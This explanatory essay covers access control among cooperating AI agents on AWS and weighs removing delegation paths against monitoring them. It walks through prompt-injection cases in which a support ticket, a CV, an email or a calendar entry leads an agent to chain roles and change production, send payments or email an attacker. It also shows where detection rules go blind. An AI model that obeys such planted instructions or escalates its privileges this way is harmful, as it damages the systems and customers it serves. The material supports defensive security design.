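# Access control among cooperating AI agents: removing delegation paths or monitoring them

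## How one agent comes to act with another agent's permissions

Access control is the part of computer security that determines what each identity may do, such as read a file, change a database or restart a server. These identities now include AI agents as well as people and ordinary programs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model (LLM) that plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Organisations have begun to run several agents together, each with its own job and permissions, and the agents hand work to one another. One agent can then often cause actions that only another agent has permission to perform. Any route that allows this is called a delegation path. A designer can delete the path before the system runs, leave it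 open and monitor how agents use it, or narrow it and check every use.

In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on agentic AI written with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The announcement lists privilege escalation, in which an identity gains permissions that nobody meant it to have, among the new risks. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agencies also warn that a single compromise does more damage when the agent has too many privileges.

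Suppose a company runs three agents on the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Intake agent reads support tickets from outsiders. It needs customer data to answer them, so it takes on the permissions of the Records agent about 900 times a month. The Records agent manages the customer database. About twice a month, it needs a change to the production systems (the live ones that customers use), so it takes on the permissions of the Deploy agent. The Intake agent never needs the Deploy agent's permissions.

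### Assuming a role on AWS

A principal is any identity to which a system can grant permissions, such as a person, a program or an agent. A role is a named set of permissions that a principal can take on for a limited time. In AWS, the service that stores these permissions is called IAM (identity and access management). According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a user account belongs to one person and can have a password or long-term keys, whereas a role has no long-term keys and can be assumed by any principal with the right authorisation. Software can hold a role from the moment it starts. AWS explains in *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* that services such as Lambda, which runs customers' code, assume a role and pass its temporary credentials to that code. The three agents in the example run this way, each under a role named after it.

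Two policies govern a role. The permissions policy lists what a holder of the role can do. The trust policy lists the principals that may assume the role and any conditions they must meet, such as connecting from a given range of network addresses or supplying a multi-factor authentication code.

Suppose Intake needs a customer's record. The exchange, which AWS documents under the name of the request, *AssumeRole*, runs as follows.

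1. Intake sends AWS an AssumeRole request that identifies the Records role. The request includes a label for the session, which administrators can later see in the logs, and may ask for a particular duration.
2. AWS compares the request with the trust policy of the Records role. If that policy does not cover Intake, or the request fails one of its conditions, AWS refuses.
3. AWS also considers Intake's own permissions policy. If the two roles belong to different AWS accounts, that policy must allow the request too. If they share an account and the trust policy names Intake directly, the trust policy is enough. If the trust policy names only the account as a whole, Intake again needs a permission of its own.
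4. AWS returns temporary credentials, which consist of an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token, with an expiry time.
5. Intake uses these credentials for its later requests, and AWS treats those requests as coming from the Records role.

The exception for roles in one account is easy to overlook. If the Records trust policy names Intake, and an administrator deletes the permission only from Intake's own policy, Intake can still assume the Records role. The opposite mistake is to name the whole account in the trust policy, which AWS warns may let in more principals than the administrator intended.

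Credentials last one hour by default. The caller can request a session as short as 15 minutes or as long as the role's maximum, which the administrator sets between 1 and 12 hours. Role chaining, which means using the credentials of one assumed role to assume another, is limited to one hour whatever the role's own maximum. A request for longer fails, and customers cannot raise the limit, as AWS confirms in *Can I increase the duration of the IAM role chaining session?* The limit does not cover a first step from user credentials into a role, or applications that get their role from an Amazon EC2 virtual machine, according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*. Intake already runs under a role when it starts work, so even its routine step to Records counts as chaining.

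Each set of credentials lasts at most an hour, but this limit does not restrict the number of hops or stop a caller from requesting a new session when the old one ends. An hour is also a long time for software that can send many requests a minute.

AWS advises people who run into the limit to avoid chaining within one account by adding the second role's permissions to the first. In the example, this would remove the path from the configuration but give Intake the Records permissions permanently, so Intake could do at least as much as before.

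A caller can also ask for less than the whole role. It attaches a session policy to its request, and the session then has only the permissions that appear in both places:

permissions of the session = permissions of the role ∩ session policy

A session policy cannot add permissions, but it is optional and the caller supplies it, so an attacker who controls Intake's requests can leave it out.

### Paths that do not use role assumption

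Intake could get the same work done by sending Records a message asking it to update the address on the account. Records carries out the request under its own permissions, so Intake needs only permission to contact Records and never receives its credentials. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a finance assistant that has access to a transactions database and tells a summarising agent to summarise recent transactions. The summarising agent then works on customer records, although no policy ever gave it that access. The article calls this a ghost permission.

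Agents can also pass a token, a piece of data that proves authority to whatever service receives it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, relies on a login pattern in which a person clicks "Allow" and one client program receives a token of limited scope. O'Reilly's article points out that this pattern does not cover the case in which agent A delegates to B and B starts C. At each hop, the agent either reuses the original token, which gives it more authority than its subtask needs, or has no token, which makes the hop untraceable. Many tokens are bearer credentials, meaning that anyone who holds one can use it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, therefore counts theft and replay of tokens as a separate threat. Temporary AWS credentials can also be passed on. A network condition in the trust policy restricts where a caller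 may assume a role from, but AWS notes that it does not restrict where the caller uses the credentials afterwards.

The last path is a shared tool with its own role. If a reporting tool can read the whole database, every agent that may call the tool can obtain whatever the tool will put in a report, because the database checks only the tool's identity. AWS gives an example in *The confused deputy problem*. Its logging service, CloudTrail, writes logs to storage that customers designate. If a customer's storage policy authorises CloudTrail regardless of who configured it, a stranger who knows the storage's name can have CloudTrail write the stranger's logs there.

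An administrator who reads every trust policy will find the role assumptions but can miss the access that agents gain through messages, tokens and tools. O'Reilly's article similarly notes that each step in a chain inside a single company may look acceptable, and that the problem lies in how the steps combine.

### Confused deputies and injected instructions

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate permissions for a party who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, the classic account, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the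 write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the company's billing information.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the administrators added the licence. In his diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to indicate which it was using for each file. An agent that has assumed a role is in much the same position, because a program can keep both its own credentials and the role's and use either. AWS describes the caller as giving up its own permissions while using the role, which fits a person switching roles in a web console but not necessarily a program.

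Cloud providers have remedies for the older form of the problem. In AWS's example, a monitoring company assumes a role in each customer's account, and a dishonest customer gives it the name of someone else's role. To prevent this, the monitoring company assigns each customer a unique value, called an external ID, and sends it with every request it makes for that customer. Each customer's trust policy requires the matching ID. This works because ordinary code attaches the ID and the customer cannot change it.

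It does much less for an agent because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system does. Database engineers solved a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, with queries that keep commands and data apart, so the engine never runs data as a command. An LLM has no such separation, because everything in its prompt is text from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Training and markup can make injection harder, but David C argues that it may never be eliminated, and he calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies. He endorses a rule of thumb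 from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

By that rule, Intake should have the privileges of whoever wrote the ticket, who has almost none, but it has those of Records. An external ID would not help, because every request does come from Intake, whether the company's instructions or a stranger's ticket prompted it.

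A second agent in the chain makes the problem harder. Developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction, as Reid and colleagues note, so an agent tends to treat another agent's request as legitimate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. A user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that the task was read-only, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and acts on the request. The service at the end of the chain can verify the caller but cannot detect that the request originated in a stranger's email.

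### How a ticket could reach production

Suppose a ticket reports a billing error, then gives instructions to assume the Records role, assume the Deploy role, and replace a file on the live servers. If Intake's model follows these instructions, the attacker needs two grants of access.

The Intake agent first requests the Records role. The Records trust policy names Intake, so AWS approves the request, as it does about 900 times a month. Intake then uses its new Records credentials to request the Deploy role. The Deploy trust policy names Records, so AWS approves that request too. The Records agent takes no part in this and may not even be running. AWS trusts whoever holds the Records role, and Intake can hold it for up to an hour.

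Both grants had good reasons behind them. Intake cannot answer tickets without customer data, and Records does occasionally need a production change. No administrator ever decided that a program reading strangers' text should be able to alter the live systems. The two decisions produced that result together, and a reviewer who looked at either one alone would have had little to object to. The useful measure here is reach, meaning everything a compromised agent could affect, directly or through delegation paths. With P(X) for the permissions attached to X's own role:

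Reach(Intake) = P(Intake) ∪ P(Records) ∪ P(Deploy)

This version of the attack assumes that Intake's model can send arbitrary AWS requests, for instance through a command-line tool. A more careful company would give the model only a fixed function for looking up records, and ordinary code would make the AWS request. The attacker would then have to go through the Records agent. The ticket leads Intake to include an "urgent production fix" in a message to Records, the Records model accepts it as a request from another agent, and Records assumes the Deploy role. Misleading two models is presumably harder than misleading one. The role configuration also looks entirely normal, because Records is the principal that is supposed to request the Deploy role.

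### When each design makes its decision

The simplest way to tell the three designs apart is to ask when the decision about that Deploy request gets made.

With static removal, an administrator decides which delegation paths to remove before the system goes into operation. If the administrator deletes Records from the Deploy trust policy, and no other grant covers it, the malicious request fails, and so do the two legitimate ones each month. AWS still checks policies when a request arrives, but it applies the administrator's earlier decision without regard to the task behind the request. Surapani and colleagues find the same limit in the large cloud providers' built-in access controls, which can establish that an agent may call a given interface, but not that a particular call serves the task a person delegated.

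Detection comes after the action. The system logs that Records assumed the Deploy role, and software or a person examines the log and raises an alert. Surapani and colleagues object that this supports audits but cannot prevent irreversible effects. That is true of any single action, but an attack usually takes several. David C recommends logging partly because attackers are likely to need practice, so their failed calls may reveal them early. An alert when Intake obtains the Deploy credentials could still come in time to stop the file change, if a person or software responds fast enough.

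With inline enforcement, a component outside the model checks each request just before the action runs and can refuse it. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that delegate to one another, describes this as "the model proposes, the runtime disposes". In the example, the component might refuse any Deploy request that traces back to a ticket and allow the two a month that do not. The third design combines this check with attenuation, the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes to another agent but never widen it.

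Much of the disagreement about whether monitoring can replace removal arises because people use "runtime monitoring" for both detection and inline enforcement. Under the heading "Monitor", David C discusses logging and response. The "reference monitor" in *DelegateGuard* is a check that every data-moving operation must pass. The objection that monitoring comes too late is serious for detection but hardly applies to inline enforcement. Anyone who replies that monitors block attacks is describing inline enforcement, and must account for the delays and mistaken refusals it can cause, which alerts do not.

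## The case for removing the path

An agent cannot use a delegation path that has been removed, even if a malicious ticket causes its model to try. If no role within Intake's reach may assume the Deploy role, AWS refuses the malicious request however the ticket is worded, so the defence does not depend on a model recognising the attack. An administrator can also confirm the restriction before the system runs by reading the configuration, whereas a test of the model's behaviour covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

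Microsoft makes the same argument in its guidance on agent permissions, warning that relying on prompts instead of "hard authorization boundaries" invites prompt injection. An instruction that Intake must never touch production is just text in the model's input, like the ticket. The trust policy is outside the model, so no ticket can change it.

Removing the path applies least privilege, one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. Following the principle also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse of a privilege. Intake never needs Deploy, so by this principle Intake should have no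 route to it.

Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, favours deleting grants over adding prohibitions. If an administrator mistypes the Intake role's name in a rule that grants access, Intake's next request fails and somebody notices. If the same typo is in a rule that forbids access, Intake keeps the access, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

### Ways to remove a path on AWS

The most direct way to remove a path is to edit the trust policy of the role at its end. To cut the path from Records to Deploy, the administrator deletes Records from the Deploy trust policy, then checks for other entries that still allow Records. A trust policy can name a whole account and allow any role in it that meets a condition, such as having a name that matches a pattern or carrying a certain tag (a label attached to the role). A new role that meets the condition gains the path without any edit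 to the trust policy.

Deleting a role can also have unexpected results if someone later creates a new role with the same name. According to AWS, an entry that directly names a role refers to its internal ID, so the new role does not get the old one's access. A condition that matches the role's name, however, does admit the new role. An administrator who deletes the Records role to cut a path would therefore need to know which kind of entry Deploy has.

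Withdrawing the caller's right to assume roles is less dependable, because a same-account trust policy that names the caller is enough to let it assume the role. An explicit Deny works in either case, since in AWS a Deny that applies to a request overrides any Allow. A Deny on the Records side would also still block the request if a colleague later put Records back into the Deploy trust policy by mistake.

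Companies with many AWS accounts can group them into an organisation and use service control policies to set limits for all of them. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends such policies for actions that are inappropriate for an agent whatever its task. Switching off the logs would qualify, but production changes would not in an account where some agent has to make them.

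A permissions boundary sets a ceiling for a single role:

permissions of the role = permissions policy ∩ permissions boundary

A permissions boundary limits what a role can do, even if somebody adds permissions to the role's policy. AWS recommends boundaries for all agent roles, chiefly to stop agents from raising their own privileges by editing policies. A boundary on Records stops access from accumulating there, but it does not limit what Records can do with Deploy credentials, because AWS evaluates those requests under the Deploy role, whose permissions the boundary does not change.

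The company could also move Deploy to a separate AWS account. AWS then requires permission in both the Deploy trust policy and Records' own policy, so deleting either permission removes the path. If the administrators delete both, one mistaken edit cannot restore the path. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of arrangement, which they called separation of privilege, and compared it to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys.

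The last method replaces a role with one narrow tool. To answer a question about a bill, Intake needs only one customer's data. The company could delete the path from Intake to Records and give Intake a function that takes a ticket number, finds the customer who sent the ticket, and returns that customer's recent bills. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a component a protected subsystem. Only its own procedures can access the data, and other programs can enter it only at designated points.

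Much depends on the function's inputs. If it accepts any customer number, a malicious ticket can make Intake request every customer's bills in turn, and Intake can read as much as before. If ordinary code supplies the ticket number and the company has verified the sender, Intake can obtain only that sender's bills.

### Choosing what to cut

A company can find out which paths matter by drawing each role as a node, with an arrow from one role to another wherever the first may assume the second. A search starts at Intake, marks every role that an arrow leads to, and repeats from each newly marked role until no more appear. The marked roles and Intake's own role make up Intake's reach. The search time grows only in proportion to the number of roles and arrows, so the company can repeat the search before every configuration change and reject any change that puts Deploy within Intake's reach.

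| Path removed | Roles within Intake's reach | Legitimate uses lost per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | Intake, Records, Deploy | 0 |
| Records to Deploy | Intake, Records | 2 |
| Intake to Records | Intake | 900 |
| Both | Intake | 902 |

Removing either arrow stops Intake from reaching production, but removing the one from Intake to Records blocks 450 times as many uses as removing the other. In a larger system with several routes between two roles, efficient algorithms for the minimum-cut problem can find the set of arrows that closes every route while blocking the fewest uses.

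The number of uses is only a rough measure of how much removing a path would disrupt work, since two urgent production fixes could matter more than many routine lookups. But a person could handle two requests a month. Records could file a request, and an engineer with separate access could make the change. Handling 900 lookups this way would lose most of the benefit of having an Intake agent.

Even when removing a path disrupts little work, the restriction can weaken over time. AWS lists it as a common mistake to expand an agent's permissions whenever it hits an access error, without checking whether the access was legitimate, and then never revoke them. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the team intended. At this company, two requests would fail each month, and each failure could prompt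 someone to restore the path. AWS recommends quarterly reviews to find and remove unused access.

AWS also lets an administrator remove a path for some sessions and keep it for others. When a caller assumes a role, it can attach a label called a source identity to the session. Nobody can change the label, and it follows the session into any further role. A session with a source identity can assume another role only if that role's trust policy permits callers to set one. An administrator could therefore require Intake to attach a source identity when it assumes Records, and leave the permission to set one out of Deploy's trust policy. A Records session that Intake started could then not assume Deploy. Records sessions without a source identity still could, so the company could keep making its two production changes a month.

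This blocks the attack in which Intake assumes both roles in turn, but not the one in which Intake sends Records a message about an "urgent production fix" and Records then assumes Deploy in its own session. Removing the path from Records to Deploy stops both attacks. The drawing therefore needs arrows for messages and shared tools as well as role assumption, and a cautious administrator would assume that an agent might do anything another agent can ask of it.

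### Predicting reach when permissions can change

The search shows what Intake can reach under the present configuration. Predicting reach is much harder if agents can change the configuration themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the difficulty by asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever access a certain file. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may edit that list, and so on.

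Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a program could gain a right it lacks. Their model represents permissions as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects are also objects, so one program can have rights to another. A system has a finite set of commands. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed series of operations, which can add or delete a right or create or destroy a subject or object. A starting table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that lacked it.

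The proof shows that such a system can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. One subject stands for each cell of the tape that the machine has visited. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds to itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
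3. Each command carries out one possible move of the machine by deleting the old symbol and state and adding the new ones. When the machine moves past the last cell, the command creates a new subject.
4. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state.

An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

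An administrator can still prove that one particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages, which no algorithm can detect in every grammar, although a designer can prove that a given language has none. They also found that an algorithm can decide safety if every command consists of a single operation, but such a system cannot create a file and make the creator its owner in one command. If no command can create anything, safety is decidable, but deciding it probably takes exponential time. Banning new roles would therefore not make the general problem easy if agents could still pass existing permissions to one another.

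*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li) later corrected two errors in the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper, one in a proof about single-operation systems and the other in an argument about a variant definition of safety. The main result stands. Many researchers had taken it to cover every system in which the owners of resources decide who gets access. *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (Li and Tripunitara, 2005) calls this a myth and gives an algorithm for deciding safety in one well-known system of that kind, in time that grows as the cube of the input size.

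The take-grant model avoids the difficulty by fixing the rules in advance. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes a graph whose arrows carry rights and which subjects can change in only four ways:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right that the node has.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right that the subject has.
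- Create: a subject can add a new node and give itself rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights that it has over a node.

Every take-grant system has the same rules, so researchers could work out once which patterns of arrows let a right pass from one node to another. A program then only has to search the graph for those patterns, which takes time proportional to the graph's size, even though subjects can create any number of new nodes. In Harrison and colleagues' model, each system has its own commands, so an analyst cannot rely on one set of patterns.

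Role assumption resembles the take rule, since Intake can take whatever Records has, including the ability to take from Deploy. But in the take-grant model, two cooperating subjects can also pass rights backwards along a "take" arrow, so the direction of the arrow between them doesn't matter. Something similar could happen on AWS if agents could edit trust policies, because Records could open a path to itself for an agent that had none.

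If the administrator forbids agents to edit policies, create roles or alter the tags that policies rely on, the arrows in the graph stay fixed while the agents run, and the simple search gives the right answer for role assumption. The ban has to cover every role an agent can reach, because if Deploy can edit policies, an agent that obtains Deploy can change any arrow in the graph.

Administrators can still change permissions, so the analysis must assume they do so responsibly. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects from the table before the analysis. Li and Tripunitara argue that this is wrong because an attacker may use a trusted subject as an intermediary. They keep trusted subjects in the model and assume only that they do not start changes themselves. In the example, an analyst who trusted Records and deleted it from the drawing would miss the route from Intake to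 Deploy.

Bishop also points out that information can move even when no right is transferred. If a program can read from one place and write to another, it can carry information between them. Records reads Intake's messages and can write to production through Deploy, so text from a stranger could influence production without Intake gaining a right to it.

### Keeping duties apart

Static separation of duty is a rule that no principal may hold two permissions that are dangerous together. Administrators enforce it when they assign permissions, without regard to what the principal has done before. For this company, a sensible rule would be that no agent may both read text from outsiders and change production:

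for every agent A, Reach(A) must not contain both "read outsiders' text" and "change production"

The rule has to cover everything an agent can reach, including through delegation. Intake's own role contains no production permissions, so a check of that role alone would miss the access Intake gets through other agents. A check of everything Intake can reach would fail until the administrator removes the delegation path. Microsoft recommends a similar check on combined permissions, as well as separate roles for reading and writing when an agent both investigates a problem and fixes it.

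Separating duties between two agents helps less if one accepts whatever the other sends. The separation is stronger if the second duty belongs to an engineer who checks the request independently, or to code that ignores free text.

### Credentials that outlive the change

One objection to static removal is that it may take effect too late. AWS checks the Deploy trust policy when a caller requests credentials, but not when the caller uses them. An attacker who obtained Deploy credentials through Records one minute before the administrator removed the path could keep using them for another 59 minutes. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* confirms that credentials stay valid until they expire and that nobody can revoke the credentials themselves.

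AWS checks a role's permissions at every request, so an administrator can make temporary credentials useless after they have been issued. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a "Revoke active sessions" button, which attaches a policy to the role that denies every action to credentials issued before a cut-off time. The cut-off is about 30 seconds after the administrator confirms, to allow for the delay before the policy takes effect everywhere. Everyone using the role loses access, including legitimate users, who may lose unsaved work and must request new credentials. Sessions that start after the cut-off work normally.

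The administrator should therefore remove the path first and then revoke the sessions. In the opposite order, the attacker could assume the role again after half a minute. Even in the right order, the attacker may be able to start a new session after the revocation, because policy changes can take a few minutes to apply, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. A second revocation, once the trust policy change is in force, would cover any such session.

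Revocation also applies to one role at a time. If the administrator revokes only the Records sessions, Deploy credentials that an attacker obtained through them still work. When sessions carry a source identity, the administrator can instead deny every session with Intake's label without affecting other users of the role.

These steps matter mostly for a system that is already running, because no old sessions exist if the administrator removes the path before the agents start. For later changes, Microsoft advises companies to practise revocation in advance, including disabling an agent's identity and rotating its credentials.

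### Misuse of the permissions that remain

The more serious objection is that removal does nothing about misuse of the access an agent keeps. After the company cuts the path from Records to Deploy, Intake still assumes the Records role about 900 times a month. An attacker can write a ticket that tells Intake to send another customer's address or change the details on an account. AWS approves these requests because they use the same role and are of the same kind as legitimate ones.

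The administrator can narrow that access too. A read-only role would prevent changes to accounts, and the tool that looks up customers by ticket number would prevent most disclosures. But an agent that answers customers has to read some private data and send messages to outsiders, and those two permissions are enough for it to send data to the wrong person. Intake's privileges also have to cover every ticket it might handle, so it will usually have more than any single ticket requires.

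Supporters of removal can accept this, because least privilege is only meant to limit the damage. In the example, removing the path that is used twice a month protects the production systems, but the whole customer database stays exposed through the path that Intake uses every day. For many companies, a leak of that database would be worse than damage to the production systems.

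## The case for keeping the path and watching its use

The company needs the path from Intake to Records, so it has to monitor that path whatever it decides about Deploy. Supporters of detection would also keep the path from Records to Deploy open, log every use, and intervene when a use looks wrong.

An administrator can work out which permissions an ordinary program needs because its developers fixed its steps in advance, but an agent's steps depend on what it finds. In *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, Apelblat, who runs the security company Token Security, describes agents that begin with an outage or a support request and change direction as they learn more. Apelblat concludes that software should compare an agent's behaviour with its declared purpose while it runs. This unpredictability also suggests that an administrator who deletes paths in advance will sometimes delete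 one that a legitimate task needs.

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a language model read 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of agents doing office, messaging, travel and banking work, and list the tools each task would require. For at least 15% of the tasks, the list left out a tool the agent needed.

A deleted path may also come back. Administrators often grant overly broad access to avoid breaking workflows, according to Help Net Security's *Securing agentic AI with intent-based permissions*, and such a grant could reopen the path with no alert on it. That is worse than leaving the path open and monitoring it from the start.

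Logs can also show which grants the agents use. If Records has not assumed a particular role in a year, an administrator can delete that path with little risk to routine work. But an emergency path may still be necessary after a year without use, and an agent may regularly use a path out of habit when a narrower one would do.

### Optimistic access control

The idea of allowing an action first and judging it later is older than AI agents. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, called it optimistic access control. In his example, an employee with a deadline finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. The administrator is away, and the employee doesn't have permission to edit the configuration file. The usual rule, which blocks the edit, protects the printer but makes the employee miss the deadline.

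Povey divided actions into legitimate, dangerous and questionable ones. The system explicitly allows legitimate actions and forbids dangerous ones. Questionable actions, like the edit to the printer file, may be justified but need privileges that the user does not normally have. A conventional system refuses them, whereas an optimistic system allows and records them so that an administrator can later reverse any that were unjustified.

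Under Povey's rules, the system must refuse to run any operation that doesn't come with a second operation to return the data to a valid state. The system must also keep a log of everything needed to reconstruct and reverse each action, which users can add to but not alter. Povey's prototype, tudo, saved a copy of a file before a user changed it and could restore the old contents.

Hospitals have a similar arrangement, known as break-the-glass access. A doctor who lacks permission to open a patient's record can open it in an emergency, and someone reviews the decision later. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes how such schemes balance giving people enough access to do their jobs against the risk of breaches. Povey thought that optimistic control suited health care, where delay can do harm, but not financial systems, where the risk of fraud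 outweighs the benefit.

In the example, the two production changes a month are questionable actions. The company could let Records make them, save the previous version of each file, and have an engineer review every change the next morning. The reviews would be little work for the engineer, and urgent fixes would not have to wait.

Povey stated the assumptions behind his scheme, and they hold less well for agents. He assumed that users generally behave well, partly because an administrator can warn or punish those who don't. Punishing an agent does not deter the stranger who wrote the ticket. He also assumed that questionable actions are rare, which holds for Records' two changes but not for Intake's 900 lookups.

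Povey's last assumption was that an administrator can repair the damage, but he found a serious problem with it himself. If a user loosens the permissions on the system's password file, tudo can restore them, but the administrator cannot know what the user did in the meantime, because tudo does not log actions users take outside it. Similarly, if an attacker uses Deploy to open a back door for ten minutes, restoring the file will not remove whatever came through. After building the prototype, Povey called least privilege "sagely advice".

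Undoing errors works better when the errors stay in one place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that lets the company's coding agent edit project files without a check on each edit, because developers can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested automatic recovery. When a monitor flagged a run, the system restarted the agent from the last step at which it had gathered facts. This recovered 45% of failed runs, against 16% for a control that only resampled, and raised overall task success from 52% to 73%. More than half of the failures remained, though, and rerunning a task cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

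### From log entry to disabled credential

*AWS STS Role Chaining* (2024, updated April 2026), a rule published by the software company Elastic, is a practical example of detection. It detects the first time one role assumes another, such as the first time Records assumes the Deploy role. STS is the AWS service that issues temporary credentials.

1. AWS grants the request, and CloudTrail writes a log entry that includes the calling role, the target role, the time and the caller's network address.
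2. The entry reaches Elastic's database. Every five minutes, the rule searches the entries that arrived in the last six minutes for successful AssumeRole requests from callers that were already using an assumed role.
3. For each match, the software checks whether the same pair of roles appeared in the previous 10 days. If not, it raises an alert of medium severity.
4. An analyst compares the permissions of the two roles, examines activity in the 30 minutes before and after, and asks the roles' owners whether they expected the request.
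5. If the request looks malicious, the analyst saves the log entries as evidence and revokes the role's sessions, or attaches a policy that denies the role every action.

Elastic's instructions include attaching that policy to the originating role, which is Records here. The analyst also has to revoke the Deploy sessions, since each revocation covers only one role.

Other agents may also be partway through work that the attacker started. Reid and colleagues point out that in long delegation chains, revoking permissions during a task must interrupt the agents working on it. A system that checks permissions only when a task begins would let them carry on.

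### New paths and established ones

The rule works well against paths that nobody expected. Suppose an administrator mistakenly adds Intake to the Deploy trust policy, and an attacker makes Intake assume Deploy directly. The log has no earlier example of Intake assuming Deploy, so the rule should trigger an alert within minutes of the new entry reaching the log.

Misuse of the path from Intake to Records raises no alert, because Intake assumes Records about 30 times a day and the pair always appears in the last 10 days of logs.

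If the two monthly uses of the path from Records to Deploy fall 15 days apart, each comes after the 10-day window has passed, so both raise false alerts. But for 10 days after each use, an attacker can take the same path without raising an alert, so the rule misses attacks during two-thirds of the month. An attack in the remaining third does raise an alert, but the analyst may well take it for another routine change.

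A 30-day window would remove the false alarms, but it would also remove any chance of catching the attack. Excluding known pairs from alerts, as Elastic suggests, would have the same effect. Because the path is so rarely used, the company would do better to write its own rule that alerts on every use and have an engineer check that each alert matches a planned change.

The log fields that the rule compares also omit part of the attack. If Intake assumes Records and then uses its credentials to assume Deploy, the rule treats Records as the caller, as it would in a legitimate change. An analyst would have to trace the session back to Intake, which is easier if the session carries a source identity. The rule also ignores requests that AWS refuses, so detecting an attacker's failed attempts would require a second rule.

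Settings that reduce false alarms can unexpectedly leave a path unmonitored. An earlier version of Elastic's rule covered only chaining within a single account, because chaining between accounts is common and caused too many false alarms. If this company had moved Deploy to a separate account for safety, that version would have stopped monitoring the path.

### Comparing actions with the task

Detecting misuse of an established path requires knowing what the agent was supposed to be doing. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) defines aligned actions for agents that operate computers. An action is aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not some other instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably count as contributing to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful step can still be aligned.

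*MetaPermit* (2026) grades the tool an agent chooses as direct, prerequisite, supporting or misaligned. When a customer asks about a bill, fetching the bill would be direct and finding the customer's account number would be a prerequisite. Checking for a recent price change might be supporting, since Intake could answer without it. Changing another customer's address would be misaligned.

Shavit's system makes this comparison against a plan written before the agent starts. A language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes down which tools the task needs, any limits on their inputs, and sometimes the order in which to call them. Ordinary code checks each call against the plan. In one test, a user asked who was attending an event, and the calendar entry contained hidden instructions to email an attacker. The plan included only calendar and contact lookups,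 so the system flagged the email.

This depends on a trustworthy request, but Intake's tickets come from strangers. If the detector treats the ticket as the task, an instruction in it to change another customer's address will look like part of the job. In Shavit's results, the audit did no better than chance at noticing when a different person took over a session, because the newcomer's requests defined new tasks and the agent's actions matched them. For Intake, the detector should compare actions with the company's own description of the job, such as answering questions about the sender's account.

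The same problem arises when one agent delegates to another. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent receives its instructions as if they were the user's, so a monitor that covers only the sub-agent will classify the task as authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when it is delegated, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user asked for. A detector on Records would need Intake's original ticket as well as Intake's message.

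### Measured detection rates

Researchers have published some detection rates, but *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, found no approach among the papers it covered that directly addressed anomalies in how agents execute tasks.

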